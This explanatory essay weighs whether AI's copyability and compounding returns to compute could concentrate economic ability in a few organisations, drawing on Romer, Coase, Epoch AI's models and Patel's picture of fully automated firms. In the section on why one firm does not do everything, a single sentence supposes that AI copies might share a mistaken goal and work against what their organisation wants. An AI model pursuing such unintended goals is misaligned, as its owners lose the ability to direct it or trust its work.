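# Compounding returns to AI and the concentration of ability in organisations

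## What is claimed, and the economics needed to judge it

Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether AI could concentrate an unusually large share of a society's ability in a few organisations. An organisation's ability is what its people and AI workers can get done together, where an AI worker is one running copy of an AI model with a job to do. The organisations discussed are usually corporations, though a ministry or an army would count too. The idea rests on the fact that an AI worker, unlike a human worker, can be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, and whoever has the file and enough computers can run thousands of copies at once.

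The argument has four steps:

1. An organisation can reuse the expertise in a trained model as often as it likes, paying only for the computing.
2. Reuse gives increasing returns to scale: an organisation that doubles everything it puts in gets more than double out.
3. Some organisations turn those returns into a lead over the rest, and the lead grows.
4. Ability therefore gathers in those few organisations.

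The argument that AI makes expertise reusable starts with skills that experts cannot explain. A senior lawyer has a feel for hard cases but cannot write it down for a junior, who has to spend years acquiring it. A model's skill is just as hard to put into words, but *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, points out that it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers set by training), which can be copied to another machine. Scarce talent then costs a lot to create once and very little to use afterwards. The chapter assumes AI that outperforms people in most fields and does not consider how likely that is. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter came out.

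Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Reuse fails where a job depends on things the model never learned, such as the habits of one factory or one client. Increasing returns fail if the copies interfere with each other's work, or if something other than intelligence runs short. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, raised the problem of shortages in a 2024 essay that Chatterji and colleagues discuss, asking which factors become limiting when intelligence is very high.

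The claim that the lead grows is the most contested step. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) offers a strong version, a conjectured feedback loop in which AI makes capital more important and makes it easier to extract value from information, so investors learn to pool their money and hand decisions to a few people or AI agents. The paper concedes that, historically, nobody had settled when large pools of capital earn more than small ones.

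*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a more limited claim. In its formal model, firms reinvest part of their profits in data, computing and organisational know-how, and concentration reinforces itself only past a threshold. One way to cross the threshold is for a 1% increase in those assets to raise output by more than 0.45%, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. If open-source AI spreads the same capabilities without large investments, the effect weakens and may reverse.

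A society's ability need not become concentrated in a few organisations, even if the leaders keep extending their leads. A thousand organisations might each pull ahead in a different trade, and none would then hold a large share of the country's ability.

### Rival and non-rival inputs

Most inputs to production are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives a surgeon's time, space on a highway and irrigation water as examples. The Pythagorean theorem is non-rival, since any number of people can use it at once without using it up. So is oral rehydration therapy, the recipe of salts, sugar and water that saves children with severe diarrhoea. The same recipe can be used for any number of doses, though each dose needs its own ingredients.

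In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer, whose work Jones describes, contrasted a design with the ability to add. A design costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy. The ability to add is tied to a human body, which can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. When a trained AI model has a skill of this sort, the skill can be copied at almost no cost, like a design.

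An AI worker is only partly non-rival. Any number of copies can use the same model at once, but each copy needs chips and electricity that no other copy is using at that moment. Running a thousand copies takes roughly a thousand times as much inference compute (the computing used to run a model) as running one, although the training compute (the computing used to make the model) is needed only once.

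A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Romer notes that the owner of a computer program can do this through the law or encryption, but nobody can stop others from using a theorem. Excludability probably matters more for concentration than rivalry does. A non-rival input raises everyone's output if everyone can use it, but only the owner gains if the owner withholds it. An open-weight model might raise everyone's output, since anyone may download and run it.

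### Constant and increasing returns

A firm can double its output of computers by building a second, identical factory with equally good workers and the same materials. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Increasing returns arise because the firm does not have to invent the computer again for the second factory.

Romer worked through a case with disk drives. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds one factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. With two factories and 200 workers it makes twice as much storage from the same design. Had it also spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories and workers could make. Doubling every input, design work included, therefore triples the storage. In symbols, let *A* stand for the non-rival inputs, *X* for the rival ones, *F* for the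 output they yield and λ for any number above 1:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

Increasing returns give each seller some power over price, but whether one seller takes the whole market depends on how easily others can enter with something different. Romer's own model has increasing returns and many firms. Each firm pays once to design its own product and sells it for more than the cost of making one more unit, because otherwise it would never recover the design cost. New firms keep entering with other products until a design earns back only what it cost over its whole life. Increasing returns alone therefore don't imply giant firms, although *AI and the Economy* (2026) roughly makes that inference, reasoning that high training costs and low running costs lower the average cost of large firms, so that AI-intensive industries "naturally tend toward greater concentration".

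### One-time and compounding gains

A firm can become more productive without pulling further ahead each year. The invented firms below all start from an output of 100 and grow by 5% a year before AI arrives. One gains 20% at once and then keeps growing at 5%. Another gets no immediate gain, but its growth rate rises to 8%.

| Firm | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
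| No AI, 5% growth | 100 | 128 | 163 | 265 |
| One gain of 20%, then 5% growth | 120 | 153 | 195 | 318 |
| Growth rises to 8% | 100 | 147 | 216 | 466 |

The firm with the single gain stays permanently 20% ahead of the firm without AI. The faster-growing firm is 15% ahead after five years, 33% after ten and 76% after twenty. It does not overtake the firm with the single gain until the seventh year, so the one-time gain can easily look more important in a few years of data. Compounding could also be stronger, with each gain speeding up the next. If the growth rate started at 5% and rose by one percentage point every year, output would reach about 1,460 after twenty years, provided there was enough demand for it.

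Jones points out that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while one new idea, such as the code for the first spreadsheet, can make any number of workers more productive. Accumulating objects brings diminishing returns and cannot sustain growth by itself. By that reasoning, an organisation that uses AI to do its present work more cheaply probably gets a one-time gain. For the gain to compound, the AI workers would have to keep improving the organisation's next product or process, or the next AI model.

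### Why one firm does not do everything

The argument about the factory across the street assumes that the second factory runs as well as the first. But somebody has to manage both, and economists have long argued that management limits how large a firm can grow.

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. Economists described an economy coordinated by prices, yet inside a firm a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. The buyer also often cannot foresee exactly what work will be needed. An employment contract deals with both problems, because the worker agrees once, within limits, to follow later directions.

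Given this answer, Coase asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. He suggested that as a firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to organise and the person in charge makes worse use of the firm's resources. Labour or other inputs may also cost a large firm more if people prefer the non-monetary advantages of a small one. A firm therefore expands until one more transaction costs as much to organise inside it as it would on the market or in another firm. Canback observes in *Limits of Firm Size* that without some such disadvantage of size, industries would keep concentrating until one firm remained, which has not happened.

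In Coase's theory, a new technology can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone made it easier to manage people at a distance, which favours larger firms. But it also made it easier to deal with outsiders, and Coase noted that if it cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of managing, firms would shrink. AI could also have either effect, since it may make both managing and contracting cheaper.

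Later work explains why management becomes harder with size. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, groups the reasons under limited attention, knowledge lost in handoffs and diverging incentives. Two people who write and document a program can keep the whole design in mind and fix a mismatch immediately, but a team of twenty, split into several subteams, spends much of the day in meetings. Firms ration attention by sending only the hard problems upwards. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

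Each level of a hierarchy adds a handoff, and handoffs lose information because the person passing on work knows more than fits in a summary, including some things nobody could write down. Incentives also diverge, because employees have careers to think about and subteams develop aims of their own. This misalignment can compound as the organisation grows.

Copies of one AI model share the same weights and can pass on their complete working state, so they might escape some of these limits, though how far is an empirical question. Incentives could still be a problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the goals that developers give an AI to a contract that cannot cover every case, which leaves the AI's owner unsure what it is pursuing. If all the copies had the same mistaken goal, they would agree with one another but still not do what the organisation wants.

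### Three kinds of concentration

People who debate AI and concentration often mean different things by "concentration". Concentration of ability means one or a few organisations hold a large share of everything a society can get done. Market concentration means one or a few firms make a large share of the sales in a market. The supply of AI models can also be concentrated, when few developers (the organisations that train models) serve all the adopters (the organisations that buy, rent or download them).

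Any of these can occur without the others. If a government employed a third of a country's scientists and engineers and ran half of its AI workers, it would hold much of the country's ability, but this would not appear in sales figures because the government sells nothing. A company with fifty employees and the patent on the only drug for a rare disease makes every sale in its market, yet it has a tiny share of the country's ability. If two developers trained every model in use and rented them to everyone on equal terms, supply would be highly concentrated, while ability could be spread across millions of adopters. The developers might still make large profits. Chatterji and colleagues expect that concentrated control of AI would raise costs and lower margins for the firms that depend on it.

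Revenue is a particularly poor measure of ability. *AI and the Economy* cites a *New York Times* report that Medvi, a telehealth start-up with two employees, was on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue. The figure is a second-hand projection. Even if it proves right, it doesn't show how much of the work the firm and its AI did themselves rather than bought in.

For sales, at least, there are standard measures of concentration. The simplest is the combined market share of the largest firms, usually the top four. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent. It is close to zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly.

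Two invented towns show why economists want both. In the first, five bicycle shops each make 20% of sales. In the second, one shop makes 65% and seven others make 5% each. The top four shops have 80% of sales in both towns, which by the classification in *Lecture 19*, a set of university notes on industry concentration, makes each market a "tight oligopoly", meaning that a few sellers dominate it. The index separates them:

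- Five equal shops: 5 × 20² = 2,000
- One dominant shop: 65² + 7 × 5² = 4,400

American competition agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, so both towns qualify. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. Merging two of the five equal shops would add 800.

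Ability has no such index, because nobody records everything a society can do. Researchers instead use things they can count, such as people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that top firms take a rising share of the AI specialists who change jobs. This is a closer measure of ability than sales, but it leaves out the AI systems that do work themselves, which are the reason to expect anything unusual.

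### Three positions

Some argue that AI concentrates ability, because the organisations with the most computing power, data and customers gain most from each improvement and can reinvest their gains. Others argue that AI spreads ability, because capable models become cheap or free and let small organisations do work that used to need a large staff. A third view is that the gains are limited whoever owns the models, because AI still needs complements it does not replace, such as proprietary data, equipment, customers' trust and legal authority, and copying a model does not create more of them.

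## Why returns to AI might compound

A firm has to teach each human employee about its business, so hiring more people doesn't lower the training cost per person. Suppose a firm spends $100 million teaching an AI model about its products, customers and internal rules. The training costs $100,000 per AI worker if the firm runs 1,000 copies of the model, and $1,000 per AI worker if it runs 100,000.

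The saving from adding more copies shrinks, however, because each copy still needs its own inference compute. If that costs $20,000 a year (an invented figure), an AI worker costs $120,000 in its first year at 1,000 copies and $21,000 at 100,000. Increasing the number to a million saves only another $900 per copy.

A growing organisation can keep gaining by spending more on the model as the number of copies rises. OpenAI seems to do this. Its spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. No employer would spend $9 billion educating one person, but OpenAI can spread that spending over many copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number at about 7 million "digital workers", on tasks that AI can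 already do, by comparing the tokens (words or pieces of words) that AI systems process in a day with those a person gets through. The spending comes to about $1,300 for each of them.

### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has turned this idea into a formula. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running copy needs only a few dozen. Let *T* stand for training compute, *I* for inference compute and *f(T, I)* for the output they yield together, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The derivation goes as follows:

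1. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) · I, where g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute.
2. A developer can save inference compute by training more. With ten times the training compute, the same output needs 10^c times less inference compute. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c) for any x.
3. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c).
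4. Because output is proportional to inference compute, f(1, I · T^c) equals g(1) · I · T^c. As g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c.

Doubling both *T* and *I* therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI takes *c* to be around 1, in which case output rises fourfold. It illustrates the result with four models, measuring compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

| Model | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Inference compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Total | Output |
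|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C uses no more inference compute than A, but its extra training lets it do twice as much with that compute. Model D has both advantages, so it uses twice the inference compute of A and produces four times as much.

Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, either by training a small model for much longer than usual or by training it on a larger model's answers (distillation). They can also spend less on training and more on running the model, by letting it reason at length or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer.

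Human economies also have increasing returns, because any number of factories can use the same design, as in Romer's disk drive example. Epoch AI claims that AI adds another source of them. Researchers can improve a product's design in both human and AI economies, but only AI lets an organisation improve a worker once and have every copy benefit. This slightly overstates the contrast, since one good textbook can improve thousands of engineers, though each of them still has to spend hours reading it.

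### An economy that makes its own chips

Growth accelerates if the AI workers make the chips that they run on. In Epoch AI's simplified economy, chips are the only capital and never wear out, and all output goes into making more of them. Let *K* be the stock of chips and *q* the share used for training. Then

dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · T^c and dT/dt = q · K

The chips used for inference run models that make new chips, and better-trained models make them faster. The remaining chips add to the training compute. More chips therefore speed up chip-making both directly and through better models.

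Epoch AI's example sets *c* at 1, splits the chips equally between the two uses, and starts *K* and *T* at 1. Solving the equations for that case shows that the stock of chips first doubles in 1.05 units of time, and the next three doublings take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30. If training had no effect on output, every doubling would take 1.39. Epoch AI informally describes *T* as doubling each time *K* doubles, which would double the growth rate each time. The acceleration in the equations is slower, because *K* grows roughly with the square of *T*, so each doubling of the chips eventually raises the growth rate by about 41%. Growth still accelerates for any *c* above zero.

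In the example, the stock of chips becomes infinite after 3.14 units of time, which is impossible in a real economy. Some assumption has to fail before then, most obviously the assumption that chips are the only input needed to make more chips. Epoch AI itself calls the model a toy and lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic.

### Prices and limits

The formula counts output, and Epoch AI assumes stable prices. But a developer with four times as much to sell would probably have to charge less for it. Suppose the quantity sold rises fourfold whenever the price halves, which economists call an elasticity of 2. If *c* is 1, a developer that doubles its compute then sells four times as much at half the price, so its revenue only doubles and it has constant returns in money terms. Revenue grows faster than compute only if the elasticity is above (1 + c)/c, which is 2 when *c* is 1 and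 3 when *c* is 0.5.

A fall in prices leaves less money for the next round of training, and without that money the gains stop compounding. Lower prices don't reduce ability, since the work still gets done.

The trade between training and inference also has a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Beyond it, more training can't make up for less inference. This limit is less damaging than it sounds, because the trade only has to work near the mix of training and inference that a developer uses. Say that *c* is 1 and the trade works whenever training compute is between one and ten times inference compute. A developer with one unit of each can raise training to 3.16 units and cut inference to 0.316 without losing output. The ratio is then ten, the edge of the range. Running ten times as many copies raises inference to 3.16 units and multiplies output by ten. Training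 and inference are now equal again, so the developer can repeat the process.

The computing needed for a product can't fall below some minimum. Epoch AI gives the example of a model needing at least about one FLOP to write a token. Big models use billions of FLOP per token, far above that minimum, but a model would probably become too small to do its job long before reaching it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a critical size can't learn the rare and complex tasks in their training data, however much of it they are trained on. Epoch AI therefore concludes that increasing returns last for some number of doublings, but doesn't say how many.

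### How large is c?

Any value of *c* above zero gives increasing returns. Doubling all compute multiplies output by 2.8 if *c* is 0.5, and by 8 if *c* is 2.

The figure of "around 1" comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which collected evidence on several techniques. It estimates that, on most language tasks, a developer can cut training compute by one order of magnitude by increasing the compute for each use of the model by one to two orders, which puts *c* between 1 and 2. Cutting inference compute by one order of magnitude takes one to two more orders of training compute, which puts *c* between 0.5 and 1. This lower range seems safer for judging the returns of a developer that trains more so that its models need less compute to run. When a computer can easily check answers, as with programs that must pass a test, developers can trade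 much more, up to six orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate from models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. He counted tokens instead of FLOP, and larger models use more FLOP per token. If the models with more training compute were about three times as large, *c* measured in FLOP would be roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

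Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked, seems to give a lower value of *c*. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Raising the score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took either about 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which makes *c* about 0.5 for this kind of training. Developers could increase reinforcement learning this much because they started from a tiny amount, and Ord expected further gains to come mainly from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every job, so a developer can't spread that cost over more copies.

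Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord had little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the slopes are based on few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method more than doubled it. Both objections are fair, and 0.5 may well be too low for current methods.

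Ord had earlier used a more favourable rule of thumb for ordinary training on text. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he counted each order of magnitude of inference as worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, which makes *c* about 1.4.

| Estimate | Compute traded | c | Output when all compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Less training for more inference | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 times |
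| Villalobos and Atkinson | More training for less inference | 0.5 to 1 | 2.8 to 4 times |
| Forethought | Training on text for inference | about 1.4 | about 5 times |
| Ord | Reinforcement learning for inference | about 0.5 | 2.8 times |

The value of *c* also depends on the task, so no single value is likely to describe everything an AI worker does. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on a different benchmark the smaller one gained more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model, where extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and a good automatic judge can pick the best answer. This advantage shrinks as the task gets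 harder.

The best recent evidence that training and inference decisions belong together comes from very small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 106 versions of models, all with under a billion parameters, or weights, to study how best to use a fixed amount of training compute when a model will later get many attempts at each problem. The usual rule calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but much smaller models trained for much longer did better on all eight tasks. On one task, predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time, against 27.3% for the 455-million-parameter model that the usual rule favoured. Both used the same compute for training and for answering. The test counted a success if any attempt was right, which favours models that can make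 many attempts with little compute each. The paper did not estimate *c*, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the size of commercial models.

Developers' compute budgets offer a rough check. If output is proportional to I · T^c, a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of compute by using *c* times as much for training as for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives this and predicts a roughly equal split when *c* is near 1. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But in 2024 most of its research compute went on experiments, and if only the final training runs count as *T*, the implied *c* is well below 1.

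### Altman's three observations

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related argument in *Three Observations* in February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

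The logarithmic rule has reasonable support. In the OpenAI charts that Ord examined, scores rise by nearly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Altman's further claim that spending arbitrary amounts of money brings continuous gains is harder to defend, at least for inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, although newer models could use more tokens before levelling off.

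Taken alone, the logarithmic rule implies diminishing returns, since each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. If each step also multiplies value by ten, value grows in proportion to spending. Returns increase only if each step multiplies value by more than ten, and Altman offers no data to show that it does.

Revenue is the closest thing to a test of increasing returns. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion one year later. Its compute had roughly quadrupled during 2025. The two periods only partly overlap, and revenue excludes any value customers get beyond what they pay. Still, tripling revenue with four times the compute doesn't look like increasing returns. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, which fits Altman's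 claim better, although a smaller company can also grow quickly by taking customers from its rivals.

The evidence for falling costs is strong, though estimates of the speed vary widely. Altman's example was a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI, which counts the tokens a job needs as well as their price, estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running one set of benchmarks. Such figures may overstate the fall, because small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

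Altman also wrote that lower prices lead to much more use. If OpenAI's revenue tripled while the price of a given capability fell 5 to 10 times, its customers bought perhaps 15 to 30 times as much. That implies an elasticity of about 1.5 to 1.7, even if cheaper AI explains all of the growth. This rough estimate is below the 2 that a developer needs for increasing returns in revenue when *c* is 1.

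He compared AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread through the whole economy while few people thought about the companies that made it. He did not infer that a few companies would end up with most of the gains from AI. But he warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and raised the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of compute.

### Developers and adopters

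The formula I · T^c describes an organisation that controls both training and inference, as a developer does. An adopter that rents a model does not control *T*. If it pays a fixed price per token, doubling its spending buys twice as many tokens and about twice as much work, so its returns are roughly constant. When the developer releases a better model at the same price, the adopter gets more for its money, but so do its competitors.

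A rich adopter can pay for longer reasoning and so get better answers than a poor one. Forethought notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute. But the returns to this spending diminish sharply if it takes 100 times as much inference to go from 20% to 80% on a test.

An adopter has increasing returns when it builds something reusable of its own. The firm that spent $100 million teaching a model its business did this, and a firm could also do it by developing well-tested instructions or software tools for its AI workers. A $100 million investment would cost $1,000 per worker at a bank with 100,000 AI workers but $100,000 per worker at a bank with 1,000, which might reasonably decide against it. The larger bank's advantage levels off unless it keeps finding more that is worth teaching the model.

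Even among developers, increasing returns need not leave one organisation far ahead. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had 28% of the compute used by five leading developers, and SpaceXAI, the smallest, had 10%. If *c* were 1 and all five were equally skilled and divided their compute in the same way, each one's output would be proportional to the square of its compute. OpenAI would then produce about 36% of the output and SpaceXAI about 5%. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the top two developers reliably, but they show roughly how much the formula would widen an existing gap.

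When developers rent out their models, the output adds to the ability of the adopters who direct the work. A developer adds to its own ability by using copies of its models on its own projects, including research on the next model.

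## Why large organisations might gather most of the ability

An organisation with thousands of good AI workers still has to manage them, and human firms become slow and wasteful as they grow. The strongest case for concentration is that AI makes talent cheap and also makes management easier, so a firm could keep growing until it was far larger than any today.

### A firm staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company whose workers and managers are all AI. He assumes that AI can do almost anything a person can. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms will work.

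A company with capable enough AI would copy its best people. Google could run a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated programmers, with all his judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could also copy whole teams. Early SpaceX presumably succeeded partly because its people's skills fitted together, and copies of an AI team like that could work on a thousand projects at once.

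Patel expects copying to change management even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on middle managers and the reports they filter for him. Patel imagines replacing all 30,000 of those managers with copies of an AI Pichai, which could review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. The copies would have the same aims, so none would be protecting a budget or a career. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw. The copies could send it written summaries or their internal representations, or the firm could edit its weights directly to add what they had learned.

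If all this worked, a big firm would suffer much less from limited attention, lost information and conflicting incentives, but it may not work so smoothly. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), whose predictions are broadly similar to Patel's, notes that teams of AI agents have often failed to beat a single agent.

Patel also thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on inference compute for mega-Sundar's decisions. The model might simulate how regulators would react to an acquisition, then compare a thousand strategies. He doesn't estimate the total value of better decisions, but says one insight could be worth billions and the right budget is certainly above $1 billion.

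The two budgets imply very different things about the advantage of size. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending on top decisions adds a fixed fraction *b* of revenue to profit, before paying for the compute. A firm with revenue *R* should then raise its spending *S* until one more dollar brings in only one dollar, which happens at

S = b · R / 2.3

For a hypothetical firm with revenue of $400 billion, a budget of $1 billion makes sense if *b* is about 0.6%. A budget of $100 billion makes sense only if *b* is about 58%, which seems far too high for a firm that already has competent managers.

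A firm ten times as large would spend the same share of its revenue on decisions and gain an extra *b* of revenue from them. Most small rivals could probably tolerate that disadvantage if *b* is 0.6%, but they would have little hope if it is 58%.

### Firms that can reproduce

Human firms also struggle to copy themselves. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks why the best-run corporations don't take over every industry. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Corporations vary widely in efficiency, and bankruptcy removes some of the worst, but they can't replicate faithfully. When a corporation spins off a division, the new company may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* attributes this partly to top officers, who shape much of a corporation's character and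 can't be copied.

Branwen goes further and suggests that, apart from gains from new technology, the average corporation is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago. He gives no measurements to support this, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

A firm of AI workers could copy its staff, habits and accumulated knowledge together. Patel gives the example of Elon Musk, who can't start and run a hundred hardware companies in a hundred industries, though an AI with the same talents could. If each company got $100 million, starting all hundred would cost $10 billion, and the owner could use the most successful one as the template for the next hundred.

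Patel then asks why such a firm would pay a supplier's profit margin when it could copy workers to do the supplier's job. In Coase's theory, firms grow when it becomes cheaper to organise work inside them, so Patel expects much larger firms. He doesn't think one firm will inevitably absorb the whole economy.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, argues that a single firm might come to dominate. It supposes that everyone gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to earn the highest possible return. Some agents find better investments early, partly by luck. Their firms never become too big to run, because the agents can always copy themselves, so the fastest-growing firm keeps reinvesting and merging until it owns everything worth owning.

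The post is speculation without data, and the outcome depends heavily on how much faster the leader grows. If a firm starts with 1% of all capital and grows at 10% a year while everyone else grows at 8%, it will take about 250 years to own half. If it grows at 30%, it will take about 25 years. Early luck is a poor reason to expect the same firm to grow fastest for that long.

Patel suggests a better reason for a lasting lead. When anyone can copy skilled labour, firms have to rely on knowledge and data that others can't get. General Motors could obtain engineers as good as Tesla's, but not Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. These would protect Tesla's lead in cars but wouldn't help it much in banking.

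### Hayek's case for local decisions

Long before AI, economists argued over whether a whole economy could be managed centrally. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. A shipper knows which trucks will travel half-empty today, and a shopkeeper knows what surplus stock could cover a shortage. Much of this knowledge goes out of date before it reaches a planner, and some of it can't be put into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions.

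Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning also suggests that even if all the facts reached headquarters, nobody there could take them all in. These arguments apply to large firms as well as countries, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether they still hold if AI can do all the mental work that people can.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. It works in three stages:

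1. The three parties agree who will own the cafés.
2. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. They divide the proceeds according to what each party adds. A manager who owns a café can threaten to leave and run it alone, so ownership gives the manager a reason to make an effort.

Two numbers determine which form of ownership works better. The first, λ, is how many times more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. The second, α, is a manager's productivity when working alone, as a fraction of their productivity when working with headquarters and one café.

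The model divides the proceeds by averaging what each party adds to the business over all six orders in which they could join one at a time. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, and ownership doesn't affect what the manager adds in those. In a sixth of them, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In the remaining half, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, because the two managers can't team up without headquarters in this model.

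Let *v* be the value of a little more effort from a manager who works with headquarters and one café. Leaving out the third of the orders where ownership makes no difference, the manager's reward for that effort is

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The first is larger if λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership is then certainly better, because headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. A manager who would keep 20% of the productivity alone (α = 0.2) should give up the café if joint direction makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive. For a manager who would keep 50% (α = 0.5), the threshold is 2.5 times.

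Hayek's argument changes the calculation. Suppose a café is useless to anyone without its manager's local knowledge, which the manager can't pass on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café when the second manager is absent, so λ disappears from the manager's reward. The reward is v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, so the managers should own the cafés, however valuable coordination is.

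### When local knowledge can move

AI could make such knowledge transferable by learning it from sales records, transcripts or recordings of experts at work. Headquarters could then own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α would apply again. Walmart's headquarters has detailed data from every till, and may already know more about a store's customers than a local shopkeeper would.

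AI can also spread knowledge from headquarters to local managers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this may make independence practical where it wasn't before. A café owner who could rent an AI with a chain's skill in purchasing and accounting would have less reason to join the chain. In their model, though, central ownership still tends to prevail if coordination is valuable enough.

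AI also lets headquarters handle more information. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*, central ownership is certainly better if

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the condition gives these values:

| Cafés headquarters can process | Central ownership is better if λ is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

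A tenfold increase in processing capacity makes central ownership worthwhile for much smaller gains from coordination. The condition also becomes easier to meet as a chain grows, provided headquarters has enough capacity. With full capacity and the same α, the λ required falls from above 1.6 for two cafés to above 1.2 for a hundred.

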